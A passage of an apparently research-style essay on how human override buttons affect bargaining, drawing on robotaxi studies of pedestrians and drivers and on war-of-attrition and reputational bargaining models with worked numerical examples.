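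Soni and Fox suggest that the 3-second figure may partly reflect confidence in the passenger, but their other explanations make it weaker evidence of that confidence. A car moving at 0.2 metres per second was unlikely to hurt anyone. In the model, a near miss also counted as a crash if both players were in the same square, so the figure may measure the discomfort of standing close to the car. Earlier studies, including board games and virtual reality, had also produced surprisingly low crash costs. Camara and colleagues ran a board game with 16 people and no passenger with a stop handle. The players seemed to care more about saving time than about avoiding a crash, and they crashed more often when the winner got an extra chocolate.

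The fitted number also combines how bad a crash would be with how likely people thought it was, so it can't be used to estimate either one separately. Someone who considers a real collision as bad as a million-second delay, but thinks the passenger would fail to prevent it only three times in a million, will behave as if going ahead meant a 3-second delay. Someone who is sure of being bumped, but considers that only as bad as a 3-second delay, will behave the same way.

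The experiment supports the modest claim that a few people will test a human override they know about, even when they gain nothing by triggering it. It doesn't show how common this is, or whether it would happen with a fast car. A better test would vary what pedestrians believe about the operator. In virtual reality, for example, researchers could tell some people that the operator always reacts in time and others that the operator is often late, then compare how often each group steps out.

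### How people treat robotaxis

Commercial robotaxis provide evidence from real roads, much of it about Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet. Some people exploit the cars' caution. Wang (2025), in *Waymos stalled, confused as people climb, flip off from robotaxis in California*, describes a crowd in San Francisco cheering as men climbed onto a Waymo, while three of the cars stood stalled. Such incidents don't show how ordinary road users behave.

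In *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles*, Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou (2026) used recordings from Waymo's cars to study human drivers changing lanes into the space in front of another vehicle. They found 706 cases in which the other vehicle was a Waymo and 3,172 in which it had a human driver.

| Human drivers cutting in | In front of a Waymo | In front of a human driver |
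|---|---|---|
| Median gap | 7.58 m | 9.57 m |
| Median gap, at similar speeds | 7.51 m | 9.25 m |
| Gap under 10 m | 68.0% | 51.8% |
| Gap under 5 m | 9.1% | 14.4% |

Drivers typically left about two metres less in front of a Waymo. Some may have been taking advantage of a car they knew wouldn't contest the space. Others may have judged, perhaps without thinking about it, that a car which brakes smoothly and reliably needs less room. The recordings don't show which motive a driver had, but in both cases drivers are relying on the car to yield. The very closest cut-ins, shown in the last row of the table, were less common in front of a Waymo, which is harder to reconcile with reckless exploitation. Alhuraish and colleagues think the car's own braking may prevent some of these cut-ins.

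The evidence on pedestrians is more mixed. *Modeling Vehicle-Type-Specific Pedestrian Crash Avoidance Behavior in Safety-Critical Interactions* (Pu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) simulated dangerous encounters using a model trained on real encounters. Pedestrians gave way in 46% of the simulated encounters with automated vehicles and 37% of those with human-driven ones, the opposite of what Millard-Ball's model predicts. But the real data included only 411 encounters with an automated vehicle, a test car covered in visible sensors. People who had never seen such a car might well have been wary of it.

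Survey results also conflict. *Wait or cross?* (2026) cites an Australian survey of 493 people, who were more willing to cross in risky situations in front of automated vehicles than in front of human drivers. In *Analysis of safety risks in mixed driving of manual and automatic vehicles*, respondents were more cautious towards automated vehicles in all but one of the situations described. Familiarity may explain part of the difference. The minibus passengers' troubles began only after local people had learned how the bus behaved, and most survey respondents haven't had that chance.

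Pedestrians also respond to being told that a car will stop. Waymo's cars have a roof display that, according to Waymo (2024), shows pedestrians that the car is yielding to them. *Impact of eHMI on Pedestrians' Interactions with Level-5 Automated Driving Systems* (2025) reports how people said they would cross in front of a fully automated vehicle with and without an external display. With the display, the share who would cross immediately rose from 0.65% to 8.50%, and the share who would wait for the vehicle to stop fell from about 41% to 30%. So making a concession visible encourages people to use it, although most still wanted to see the car slow down or stop, or to be sure it had detected them.

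### Waymo's more assertive cars

Waymo's cars no longer always yield to pedestrians. Around the start of 2025, the Washington Post columnist Geoffrey Fowler tried crossing at a marked crosswalk near his home in San Francisco. He would step into the road and wait to see what the car did. Planetizen's *Waymo Robotaxis Often Fail to Stop for Pedestrians* reports that more than a dozen Waymos failed to stop for him in one week. According to Slashdot's *Should Waymo Robotaxis Always Stop For Pedestrians In Crosswalks?*, Waymo replied that its cars look for signs that a person intends to cross, such as forward motion. A car may therefore not stop for a pedestrian who hesitates, even if it would have stopped for someone who kept walking, so pedestrians have the usual incentive in chicken to look committed.

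SFist's *It's Not Your Imagination* (2025) reported that by June 2025 some of the cars were starting to roll before a pedestrian had completely cleared the crosswalk. In December, Waymo product director Chris Ludwick confirmed the general change in Bindley's *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (2025). Cars that were too passive disrupted traffic, so the company had been trying to make them "confidently assertive", which Ludwick said was necessary to expand in a city as busy as San Francisco.

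Ludwick spoke of disruption, not of people taking advantage of the cars, so although this looks like a company discovering the freezing robot problem and responding to it, the motive may have been different. A passive car can hold up traffic without anyone exploiting it. One of Bindley's interviewees once sat in a Waymo for several minutes behind a double-parked car while someone unloaded furniture. The cars now give up their turn less readily, but that doesn't mean they have begun to threaten people with a collision, since they can still brake for someone in front of them. Pedestrians who understand this can still force a car to stop, but they have to step further into its path.

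The cars' safety record suggests that a robotaxi can become more assertive without becoming as dangerous as a human driver. Streetsblog SF's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) reports that Waymos had 68% fewer crashes than human drivers in a four-city study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety. The study counted only collisions to which police would normally respond, so it would leave out most of the near misses that matter in a game of chicken. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) describes a CNN investigation that found close calls with pedestrians and cyclists.

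A driverless car that tries to yield can still hit someone. The Los Angeles Times' *Waymos are convenient, safe and increasingly obnoxious* (2026) reports that a nine-year-old ran into the street outside a school in Santa Monica. A Waymo travelling at 17 miles per hour braked hard but hit the child, who was not seriously injured. Pedestrians who expect every driverless car to stop overestimate its reliability, and this kind of overestimate makes an override dangerous.

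### Whether it matters that pedestrians win

A vehicle that always yields to pedestrians at crosswalks is a commercial problem for a car company, but Hansen quotes Millard-Ball as liking autonomous vehicles to the extent that they "nudge cities toward being good places for pedestrians and bicyclists". If cars become too slow to be useful in city centres, they might drop people at the edge, which could free space in the centre for other uses. Parking alone can take up nearly a third of urban land, according to *Driving change*.

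At a crosswalk where pedestrians have legal priority, human drivers arguably exploit pedestrians, because the drivers' advantage comes from pedestrians' fear of injury. A car that reliably stops removes this advantage and lets pedestrians use the priority they already had by law. It would be odd to count that as a loss to society just because the car's passenger arrives later.

The delays do matter, though, and the total grows with the number of people waiting. If a pedestrian saves ten seconds by crossing in front of a car and its one passenger loses ten seconds, the total time lost is the same as if the pedestrian had waited. If the vehicle is a minibus with twelve commuters, they lose 120 seconds between them so that one person can save ten. Someone who blocks the minibus for fun delays the passengers without saving any time.

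Cities could also respond in ways that leave pedestrians worse off. Millard-Ball points out that planners could protect traffic speeds by removing crosswalks, fencing off pavements and punishing jaywalkers more strictly. Scientific American's *How Pedestrians Will Defeat Autonomous Vehicles* describes another possibility from his paper, in which people keep driving themselves because pedestrians still give way to human drivers at crosswalks. Pedestrians would then lose the safer streets that had let them act more boldly.

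The case for yielding vehicles is weakest when the person in the way is hostile. SFist's *What Happens When the Waymo You're Riding In Gets Attacked* (2026) retells a passenger's story from the New York Times. Doug Fulop and two friends sat in a Waymo in San Francisco for six minutes while a man punched its windows. The car would not move with someone so close, and when they called the company, they learned that there was no override to get them away. The car drove off only when the man wandered far enough away. Fulop stopped using Waymo at night.

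Anders Sorman-Nilsson had a similar experience in Los Angeles, where five people on e-bikes surrounded his car and demanded that he open the doors. He refused, and later said he had felt safer than he would have with a human driver. The car's cameras were recording, and a frightened driver might have pressed him to hand over his wallet or phone to make the group leave.

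## A long standoff: who gives in first in a war of attrition

A confrontation at a crosswalk is over in seconds, but a strike or a contract dispute can last for months. The harm in these longer disputes comes from waiting, and there may never be a crash. Game theorists call this a war of attrition. Two sides want the same prize, every moment of delay harms both, and the first to quit loses the prize to the other. According to *The War of Attrition in Continuous Time with Complete Information* (Hendricks, Weiss and Wilson, 1988), Maynard Smith introduced the game in 1974 to study conflicts between animals, and economists later applied it to price wars and bargaining.

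In chicken, controllers with a reliable override lost because they had the last clear chance to prevent a crash. A war of attrition with no deadline has no last chance, because whoever could quit today can still quit tomorrow, after another day of losses.

### How fast each side quits

Suppose a buyer and a supplier are fighting over a contract term worth 10 to whichever gets it, and each loses 1 for every day the dispute lasts. The buyer would hold on if it knew the supplier would quit tomorrow, but would quit now if it knew the supplier would hold out for a month. In one equilibrium, both sides quit at random, so neither can predict when the other will quit.

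Each side quits at the rate that leaves the other indifferent between waiting and quitting. Waiting one more day costs the buyer 1 and wins it 10 if the supplier quits that day, so the supplier must quit at a rate of 10% a day. The same reasoning applies to the supplier, so the buyer must also quit at 10% a day. In general, each side's quitting rate equals the other side's daily cost divided by the prize's value to the other side.

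If each side quits at a rate of 10% a day, the dispute lasts five days on average. Over that time, each side loses 5 by waiting, so their combined losses equal the value of the prize. On average, neither does better than if it had quit at the start.

If the term is worth 20 to the buyer, the supplier's rate falls to 5% a day, because a smaller chance of victory is now enough to keep the buyer waiting. The buyer's rate stays at 10%. So the buyer, who has more to gain, is twice as likely as the supplier to quit first. Myatt (2005), in *Instant Exit from the Asymmetric War of Attrition*, calls this kind of equilibrium "quirky" and cites earlier theorists who thought the weaker side should concede immediately.

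There are also equilibria in which one side quits immediately. If the supplier is sure that the buyer will never quit, it gives up at once, and the buyer wins without having to wait. The same works with the roles reversed. Between these extremes, Hendricks and colleagues found that there can be a range of equilibria in which one side may quit at the start and, if it doesn't, each side then has some chance of quitting as time passes. The two sides can't both have a chance of quitting at the start, since each would rather wait an instant to see whether the other quits.

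The payoffs alone therefore don't determine who wins. *The Absence of Attrition in the War of Attrition under Complete Information* (Georgiadis, Kim and Kwon, 2019) also challenges the usual focus on gradual quitting, for disputes where the cost of fighting varies at random and the two sides would get different payoffs from leaving.

### When an override is no handicap

In the standard war of attrition, each side decides only when to quit. Neither can harden its position, because both sides hold by default until one quits. Controllers who have sent out an agent with orders to hold, and who can only call it off, face the same decision of when, if ever, to do so. The power to order the agent to hold would add nothing, since it is already holding.

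A concession-only override therefore makes its owner an ordinary player. The supplier may know that the buyer's controllers can only back down, but the supplier's only move is also to back down.

The controllers give up an advantage by keeping the override, because the supplier would quit on the first day if it knew that nobody could stop their agent. Without that advantage, they are still on equal terms with the supplier, whereas in the single confrontation a perfect override left them with nothing against any opponent who understood it.

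The override becomes a handicap when the supplier might be unable to quit, for example because it has sent an agent of its own that nobody can stop. The buyer's controllers then have to consider that the supplier may never quit, while the supplier knows that the controllers can quit at any time.

### Abreu and Gul's obstinate bargainers

Abreu and Gul (2000), in *Bargaining and Reputation*, analysed two players who have to divide a sum worth 1 but whose demands add up to more than that. Each suspects that the other might be an obstinate type, which insists on its demand forever. A player that isn't obstinate can concede at any time and take whatever the other's demand leaves over, but it has a reason to imitate an obstinate one in the hope that the other will concede first.

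Abreu and Gul called these obstinate types "irrational", but obstinacy doesn't have to be a mistake. *Reputational Bargaining*, a survey by Fanning and Wolitzky (2020), describes a model by Basak in which some bargainers lose by accepting less than a private minimum, so they hold out just as an obstinate type would. An agent whose orders nobody can change has the same effect.

As a worked example, let A and B each demand 60%, so that whoever concedes gets 40%. Delay costs them because a payment loses 1% of its value for each day it is late. If A waits a day, it loses 1% of the 0.4 that it could have had, or 0.004. If B concedes, A gains an extra 0.2. A is indifferent when B concedes at a rate of 0.004/0.2, or 2% a day. In general,

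B's concession rate = A's discount rate × (1 − B's demand) / (A's demand + B's demand − 1),

and A's rate follows by swapping the letters. Here both rates are 2% a day.

Obstinate types never concede, so each day a player holds out, the other side thinks it more likely that the player is obstinate. This probability is the player's reputation, and in this model it grows at the player's concession rate. If A's reputation starts at 0.2 and B's at 0.1, A's reaches 1 after about 80 days and B's after about 115.

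But both reputations have to reach certainty on the same day. Suppose A's got there first, on day 80. If B were free to concede, it would then do so at once, because it would have no hope of winning. If A were only pretending, it would foresee B's concession and refuse to concede just before day 80, when it was about to win the prize. That contradicts the steady rate at which A is supposed to be conceding.

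B, which would lose this race, therefore has to catch up at the start. It does so by conceding immediately with some probability, because if it might have conceded and didn't, it looks more obstinate than before. Writing z for each side's initial reputation, the formula is

weaker side's chance of conceding at once = 1 − z(weaker) / z(stronger)^k,

where k is the weaker side's concession rate divided by the stronger side's. When the rates are equal, k is 1 and only the ratio of the reputations matters. B then concedes at once with probability 1 − 0.1/0.2, or 0.5. If it is still holding a moment later, its reputation has doubled to 0.2 and the two sides are level.

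### What an override does to a reputation

Suppose A's reputation of 0.2 comes entirely from its agent, and A's controllers get an override that would stop an obstinate agent 95% of the time. If B knows this, the chance that A's side will never concede falls from 0.2 to 0.01. A is now the weaker side, and it concedes immediately with probability 1 − 0.01/0.1, or 0.9.

The table gives the result for other levels of reliability. The payoffs are for a side that is free to concede. A permanent deadlock means both sides turn out to be obstinate.

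| Worked example: how often A's override works | A's reputation | Who concedes at once | A's payoff | B's payoff | Chance of permanent deadlock |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.2 | B, with probability 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 2% |
| 50% | 0.1 | neither | 0.40 | 0.40 | 1% |
| 75% | 0.05 | A, with probability 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.5% |
| 95% | 0.01 | A, with probability 0.9 | 0.40 | 0.58 | 0.1% |
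| Always | 0 | A, for certain | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0 |

A goes from never conceding at the start to nearly always doing so, but its payoff falls by only 0.1. The whole drop has happened by the time the override works half the time. Making the override more reliable after that leaves A's payoff unchanged, raises B's and makes a permanent deadlock less likely.

The two sides' total payoff is lowest in the second row, where their reputations are equal and neither has any reason to settle early. A perfect override ends the dispute immediately, and B takes the whole benefit.

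With the override, A loses 0.1 on average but cuts the probability of a permanent deadlock from 2% to 0.1%. Without it, an agent that never concedes averages about 0.48 in this model, hardly less than the 0.50 of a side that can concede, because B is seldom obstinate too. If A loses only its share of the money in a deadlock, the override is a poor bargain. If a permanent deadlock also brings some separate harm, such as a bankruptcy or a famine, avoiding it could easily be worth losing 0.1. In this example, the harm to A would have to be about five times the whole sum in dispute.

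With a perfect override, A loses even if there is only a very slight suspicion that B is obstinate. Fanning and Wolitzky explain why, using an argument from Myerson's 1991 textbook. A side that everyone knows is free to concede will keep waiting only if it expects its opponent to soften soon. Each time the opponent doesn't, less time remains in which waiting could be worthwhile, so the waiting side must expect the opponent to soften even sooner. Before long, it can no longer believe that the opponent was pretending to be obstinate. When the players can make offers frequently, the side known to be free to concede does so immediately.

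If A has a perfect override, A is an ordinary player when B has no chance of being obstinate, but concedes on the first day when that chance is one in a thousand. Because the model is very sensitive when B's chance is close to zero, it would be unwise to apply it literally to a real dispute, where people don't know each other's probabilities that precisely.

### When the counterparty has controllers too

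B may also have controllers who can call its agent off. If their override also works 95% of the time, B's reputation falls from 0.1 to 0.005. A's is still twice as large, so B again concedes at once with probability 0.5, and the two sides' payoffs return to 0.50 and 0.40. The chance of a permanent deadlock falls to one in 20,000. But if B doesn't concede at once, it can take up to 230 days, instead of 80, before everyone who is free to concede has done so, because both sides start with weak reputations and need longer to convince each other that they won't concede.

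Once A has an override, B has no reason to adopt one too, because B averages 0.58 without one and 0.40 with one. A regulator could restore the original balance and nearly eliminate permanent deadlocks by requiring overrides on both sides, but a side that adopts an override hoping its opponent will follow is likely to be disappointed.

As both overrides become nearly perfect, small differences between the sides start to decide the outcome. Suppose each side's reputation is 0.001 and A is slightly more patient, so that its concession rate is 10% higher than B's. B then concedes at once with probability 0.47. If both reputations were 0.1, the same difference in patience would make that probability only 0.19. Fanning and Wolitzky explain that when both reputations start very low, they take a long time to build, so a reputation that grows slightly faster eventually overcomes any fixed initial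 disadvantage.

### An override that the counterparty cannot see

B responds to what it believes about A's override. If B wrongly believes A has no override, it still treats A's reputation as 0.2 and concedes at once half the time, so A keeps its bargaining strength while its controllers can still back down. If B thinks A is equally likely to have the 95% override or none, A's reputation is the average of 0.2 and 0.01, or 0.105. That is almost the same as B's 0.1, so B concedes at once only about 5% of the time.

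In Myatt's model, each side knows how much it values the prize but not how much the other does. Each side also has a small probability of "exit failure", which forces it to fight forever. As that probability shrinks towards zero, the side that seems likely to value the prize less almost always quits at once, even if it actually values the prize more. If exit failure is more common, that side quits quickly but not instantly, and the two sides fight if they look nearly alike. Controllers therefore have a reason to look determined, whether or not they are.

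Secrecy is hard to maintain, though. A firm with no override would like to prove it, and if proof is easy, a firm that offers none will seem to have an override. Using the override also reveals it. *Reputational Spillovers* (2026) models a player bargaining with two others at once. If the player concedes to one of them, the other learns that the player isn't obstinate, and the player's reputation in the remaining dispute falls to zero. Similarly, if a purchasing department calls its agent off in one dispute, its other suppliers could stop conceding, provided they hear about it and expect the same controllers to do the same again.

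In theory, controllers also can't concede just a little. Abreu and Gul showed that when both sides can make offers frequently, anyone who departs from an obstinate demand soon has to accept the other side's terms. If the manager at the purchasing firm tells the agent to come down from 60% to 58%, the supplier learns that the agent has a controller who is willing to move, and holds out for its own terms. But Fanning and Wolitzky note that in early bargaining experiments, small changes in demands didn't lead to immediate agreement.

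### Patient and stubborn controllers

The effect of an override also depends on whether the controllers would want to stop an obstinate agent, as the 95% figure assumes. Suppose that 0.05 of the original 0.2 is the chance that the controllers themselves would never accept 40%. An override can't remove that part, so A's reputation falls to about 0.058 instead of 0.01, and A concedes at once 43% of the time instead of 90%.

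Patience can compensate for a poor reputation even if the controllers are certain to concede eventually. B concedes at a rate that keeps A indifferent between waiting and conceding. If A loses less from each day of delay, a lower rate is enough to keep A indifferent, so B's reputation grows more slowly and B is more likely to lose the race. In the example with the 95% override, A's reputation is 0.01 and B's is 0.1. If A loses 0.5% a day from delay while B still loses 1%, the race is a tie and neither side concedes at the start. If A loses only 0.25% a day, B concedes at once with probability 0.68.

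Being twice as patient makes up for a reputation only a tenth as strong, because the time needed to reach certainty depends on the logarithm of the reputation but is inversely proportional to the concession rate. A firm that is days from running out of parts may have far more to fear from a visible override than one with plenty of stock and cash.

A reputation for patience can help the controllers even if B isn't sure how patient they are. Fanning and Wolitzky describe a 2015 paper by Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti in which one side may be either patient or impatient. When obstinate types are very rare and simply insist on a fixed demand, the outcome is the same as if that side were known to be patient. This no longer holds if some obstinate types can delay their first offer, because a patient player may then delay its own offer to show that it isn't impatient.

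Announcing a date for intervening is a mistake if the date is too soon. Suppose B knows that A's controllers will call their agent off after 30 days and cannot do so earlier. Waiting gives B 60% after 30 days, which is worth about 0.44 today. Conceding is worth only 0.4, so B waits. If the date is 60 days away, waiting is worth only about 0.33, and B concedes immediately. B switches from waiting to conceding when the date is between 40 and 41 days away. Schelling's house buyers had a board of directors that couldn't meet for several months, a delay long enough to pass a similar threshold.

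Controllers rarely commit to an exact date, but the counterparty may suspect that they have a limit. In 2011, Wolitzky described a bargainer who looks committed for a long time and then gives in to any demand. He showed that if such bargainers are more common than truly obstinate ones, their opponents will wait. An agent with an override could easily resemble such a bargainer, since it never wavers until its controllers back down. Fanning and Wolitzky list the effects of gaining and losing commitment over time as an open question, so the calculations here, which fix at the start each side's chance of being obstinate, leave out part of the problem.

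### The power to walk away

Each of these disputes continues until one side concedes, or never ends. Real buyers can often go to another supplier, and that option can change the game more than a better override would. Fanning and Wolitzky describe a result by Compte and Jehiel for the case where each side has an alternative that is better than what an obstinate opponent would leave it but worse than an ordinary compromise.

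If each side in the example could get 0.45 elsewhere, it would leave rather than accept 0.4 from an opponent who seemed obstinate. Looking obstinate would therefore gain nothing, so neither side would try it, and two equally patient bargainers would agree at once on about half each.

A concession-only override doesn't necessarily include this power. The manager's button accepts the supplier's latest offer, but doesn't let the manager buy from someone else. For controllers who worry about an obstinate opponent, a button for ending the talks could be more useful than one for conceding, if they have somewhere else to go. It wouldn't help in a dispute between neighbouring states, or between a hospital and the only maker of a drug it needs. The result is also much weaker if there are many obstinate types, because bargainers then tend to imitate the moderate ones, whose offers may be better than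 the alternative.

### What people do in experiments

Laboratory experiments suggest that people understand the basic incentives, but they disagree about whether people give up too soon or too late.

In *Less fighting than expected*, Hörisch and Kirchkamp (2008) ran experiments with 282 participants, most of whom played a war of attrition with a running clock. In each of 24 rounds, two people competed for a prize of 100. Each knew their own cost per second but only the range of the other's, 2.2 to 4.4 in one version. The screen showed the cost rising every second until one of them pressed a button to stop.

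In theory, someone in that version with a cost of 3.3 per second should hold out for about 18 seconds. People quit sooner than predicted. Their bids averaged about 18% too low, and the two players' combined spending was about 21% below the prediction. Behaviour didn't change noticeably over the 24 rounds. It also didn't matter whether people met the same partner six times in a row or a new one each time, so they probably weren't cooperating to save money.

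When other participants chose their limit in advance and the computer played out the contest instantly, bids were only about 8% too low, a difference that could have been due to chance. Watching the cost rise may therefore make people quit sooner. Controllers who follow a dispute day by day might likewise concede earlier than they had planned.

Oprea, Wilson and Zillante (2013), in *War of Attrition*, found behaviour much closer to the theory. Their participants took part in 3,800 wars of attrition, playing the role of firms in a market with too many competitors. The less efficient firm tended to leave, and exit times were close to those predicted. Presenting the stakes as gains rather than losses made little difference.

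Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer (2015), in *Bargaining and reputation*, tested Abreu and Gul's model, including its obstinate types. As Fanning and Wolitzky describe the experiment, participants made demands and, if these were incompatible, waited for someone to concede. Their opponent might be another person or a computer that never moved from a fixed demand, and they didn't know which. They made the computer's demand more often than participants in a control group who knew they were facing another person. They evidently saw an advantage in being mistaken for a computer that couldn't back down.

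Many still asked for an equal split, and those who fought held out longer than Abreu and Gul's model predicts. Hörisch and Kirchkamp's participants gave in sooner than predicted. The possibility of an obstinate opponent may explain the difference, because people can imitate one, but the two experiments also had different rules and payoffs.

Heggedal and colleagues, whose work Fanning and Wolitzky also summarise, ran a similar experiment in which people could leave the bargaining and take an outside option. People imitated the aggressive computer less often, as Compte and Jehiel's theory predicts. But they left too readily, and the bargaining was no more efficient than it was without outside options.

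## How far the other side raises its demands

So far the two sides have fought over a prize of fixed size, but in most negotiations the counterparty also chooses how much to ask for. A supplier who knows that the manager's button accepts its latest offer has reason to ask for more in that offer. Demand inflation is the rise in what a counterparty asks for once it knows it can make the other side concede.

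Schelling's example of a house buyer shows the same effect in reverse, since a larger forfeit lowers the price the seller can demand. The house is worth $20,000 to the buyer, who bets $5,000 that he won't pay more than $16,000. Without a bet, the seller could hold out for almost $20,000. With a forfeit of $1,000, the seller could still get $19,000, because the price and the forfeit together would not exceed the house's value to the buyer. A forfeit of $3,000 lowers the highest possible price to $17,000, and one of $4,000 lowers it to $16,000. The forfeit is the buyer's revoking cost, which is what he loses by retreating from his announced position, apart from the higher price itself.

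The seller can undo the bet by paying the third party to release the buyer. If the release cost $500, the seller could ask for nearly $20,000 again and end up almost $3,500 ahead. Schelling called a forfeit of this kind a "transfer cost" rather than a "real cost", because the money only changes hands. If everyone involved can join the negotiation, the range of possible prices is the same as before. The buyer could make the seller's task harder by betting with many people, since the seller would have to find and pay all of them.

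Union officials can commit themselves to a demand in a way that is harder to undo with money. In another of Schelling's examples, a union wants $2 and expects management to offer $1.60. Its officials persuade the members that management can afford $2, and even that negotiators who don't get close to it are incompetent. The officials might lose their jobs if they accepted $1.60, and management can hardly pay every member to think better of them.

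### Models of costly retreat

Crawford (1982) formalized Schelling's idea in *A Theory of Disagreement in Bargaining*. Two sides announce demands before they know how much they would lose by backing down. If the demands are incompatible, each side learns its own loss from backing down, but not the other's, and decides whether to stick to its demand or accept the other side's offer.

*Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment* (Dutta, 2011) gives a simpler version, in which retreating costs either nothing or more than the whole sum in dispute. For example, suppose the sum is 1 and each side, A and B, has a one-in-five chance of the high cost. If both ask for half, each gets 0.5. Suppose B asks for just under two-thirds instead.

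| Worked example: who can afford to retreat | Probability | B gets about |
|---|---|---|
| Both (they split the difference) | 64% | 0.58 |
| Only A | 16% | 0.67 |
| Only B | 16% | 0.50 |
| Neither (deadlock) | 4% | 0 |

B averages 0.56, so it does better by asking for more. A has the same incentive, and if both act on it, both will sometimes be stuck. Dutta shows that whenever the chance of a high cost is below one half, every equilibrium carries some risk of deadlock.

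Sometimes both sides learn how much each would lose by backing down before either has to concede. Dutta gives the example of a 2011 dispute in India, in which the campaigner Anna Hazare and the government made incompatible demands about an anti-corruption bill. At first nobody knew which side the public would take. Hazare then attracted enormous support, so he would have lost more credibility than the government by retreating, and the government backed down.

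*A bargaining model based on the commitment tactic* (Muthoo, 1996) assumes that both sides know from the start what backing down from a demand would cost each of them. Under certain conditions the model has only one equilibrium, in which a bargainer's share rises with her marginal cost of backing down, meaning the added cost of backing down a little further. If only one side's marginal cost rises, that side gains at the other's expense.

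Leventoglu and Tarar (2005) studied what happens when both sides can commit publicly to demands and keep exchanging offers after those demands clash. Both sides overcommit, because each does better by making a high public demand whatever the other does. The two demands can't both succeed, so the sides suffer the penalties of backing down, which they could have avoided by saying nothing in public. In *Public commitment in crisis bargaining*, Leventoglu and Tarar also found that war can result when both governments use public commitments for leverage, even if neither has any private information. This gives governments a reason to negotiate in secret.

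### Dutta's model with known costs

Dutta (2012), in *Essays on the Impact of Commitment on Bargaining and Efficiency*, shows how much the cost of revoking a demand can change what each side demands. A and B each demand a share of a sum worth 1. If the demands add up to more than 1, each side either sticks to its demand or accepts what the other's demand leaves. In the simplest version, a side that accepts also pays a revoking cost, which is the amount by which the demands exceed 1 multiplied by k1 for A or k2 for B. If both stick, they get nothing.

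Suppose both costs are 4, and A and B are about to agree on 60% for A and 40% for B. If B asked for 51%, the demands would exceed the total by 0.11. Retreating to 40% would then lose B 0.44 and leave it with −0.04, which is worse than deadlock, so B would hold to its demand. A would also lose 0.44 by accepting the remaining 49%, but it would still have 0.05, so it would accept. B can therefore get 51% by asking for it, so the 60–40 split is not an equilibrium.

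An equal split is more stable. To make its own retreat worse than deadlock, B would have to raise its demand by more than 12.5 percentage points. But A would accept no rise of 10 points or more, because the revoking cost would then use up everything A had left. So any demand high enough to commit B is too high for A to accept. *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment* (Dutta, 2023) develops the same idea in a model with many rounds, where a more moderate demand weakens the opponent's commitment by leaving the opponent more room to back down.

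In the two-stage model, the shares in equilibrium add up to 1, and A's share lies between

k1/(1 + k1 + k2) and (1 + k1)/(1 + k1 + k2).

When both costs are 4, that is between 4/9 and 5/9. The table keeps B's cost at 4 and lowers A's.

| Worked example: A's revoking cost (k1) | A's share | B's share |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 44–56% | 44–56% |
| 2 | 29–43% | 57–71% |
| 1 | 17–33% | 67–83% |
| 0.5 | 9–27% | 73–91% |
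| close to 0 | 0–20% | 80–100% |

As A's revoking cost falls to 0, B's smallest share rises from 4/9 to 4/5. With no revoking cost, A will accept any offer that leaves it something. From an equal split, B can demand 95%, which makes retreating much worse for B than deadlock, and A will take the remaining 5%. This stops working only when B already has 80%, because B would then have to demand more than the whole sum to make its own retreat worse than deadlock. A can't use the same tactic against B, because A would always rather accept B's offer than get nothing.

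The share A can get also depends on B's revoking cost, k2. If k2 is 1 instead of 4, A can get up to half even when its own revoking cost is close to 0. If both revoking costs are close to 0, almost any division is possible. A low revoking cost is therefore a handicap mainly against a counterparty whose revoking cost is high. If both are very high, the only possible division is in proportion to them, so a side with twice the other's revoking cost gets twice the other's share.

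### Free overrides

A manager who can call off the purchasing agent without paying a penalty, losing face or answering awkward questions has a revoking cost close to 0. Pressing the button is also equivalent to accepting in Dutta's model, because the manager takes whatever the supplier's latest demand leaves. By this comparison, a supplier with a revoking cost of 4 could expect at least 80% of what the two sides are bargaining over.

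The likeness is imperfect because Dutta assumes that both costs are above 0, so a completely free override is only a limiting case. Few overrides are completely free in practice, and even a small cost helps A. In the table, raising k1 from 0 to 0.5 increases A's largest possible share from 20% to 27%.

The model assumes that a side that decides to accept always succeeds, but an override may fail. If the controllers' order doesn't reach the agent in time, a demand for 95% could end in deadlock even though the controllers would have accepted it.

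Deadlock is also worth 0 in Dutta's model, which may be reasonable for a lost sale but not for a collision. Suppose each side would lose nine times the sum in dispute in a crash, as in the standard chicken example. A revoking cost of 4 would then not commit B to any demand, because B would lose at most 4 by retreating from even the most extreme one, but 9 in a crash. Both sides would rather retreat than crash, so neither could commit itself, and the model would allow any division. The prediction that B gets at least 80% therefore applies when B's revoking cost is large compared with the harm from deadlock. If a crash would be much worse for B than revoking, more depends on who has the last clear chance to prevent it and how reliable the override is.

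Pei (2025), in *Commitment, Conflict, and Status Quo in Bargaining*, predicts even greater demands. In this model, each side can stay flexible or pay a small cost to make a demand it can't revoke. If they bargain only once, neither ever commits to less than the whole sum. A player does better by committing to 100% seven times in ten and staying flexible otherwise than by always committing to 70%. In one kind of equilibrium, one side stays flexible and the other takes everything. Controllers who can only concede would be the flexible side.

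In a single round of Pei's model, bargainers have no reason to moderate their demands because an opponent who has stayed flexible will accept any demand. If each division sets a precedent for the next, patient players can end up committing to equal shares almost every time. A single crisis lacks this restraint unless the two sides expect to meet again.

### What keeps demands down

Counterparties rarely know how much the controllers will concede, and this uncertainty can restrain them. Suppose the most that the controllers will concede is equally likely to be any share from 0 to 1. If B demands a share x, it succeeds with probability 1 − x. Otherwise the controllers refuse, which costs B an amount K. B therefore averages x(1 − x) − Kx, and its best demand is

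x = (1 − K)/2.

| Worked example: cost of a refusal to B (K) | B's best demand | Chance of refusal | B's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 50% | 0.25 |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 40% | 0.16 |
| 0.4 | 0.3 | 30% | 0.09 |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 10% | 0.01 |

If B loses nothing from a refusal, it asks for half, although half of those demands fail. If B loses 0.4 from a refusal, it asks for only 0.3. A more damaging deadlock makes B more cautious, even if the controllers are no tougher than before.

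This caution can disappear when B learns about an override. Suppose K is 0.4 and B learns that the controllers will always concede at least half, but not their exact limit. B raises its demand from 0.3 to 0.5, which the controllers never refuse. Demanding more isn't worth the risk, because each extra percentage point raises the chance of refusal by two points. The demand inflation is 0.2, and B's average payoff rises from 0.09 to 0.5. Most of that gain comes from knowing what the controllers will certainly accept.

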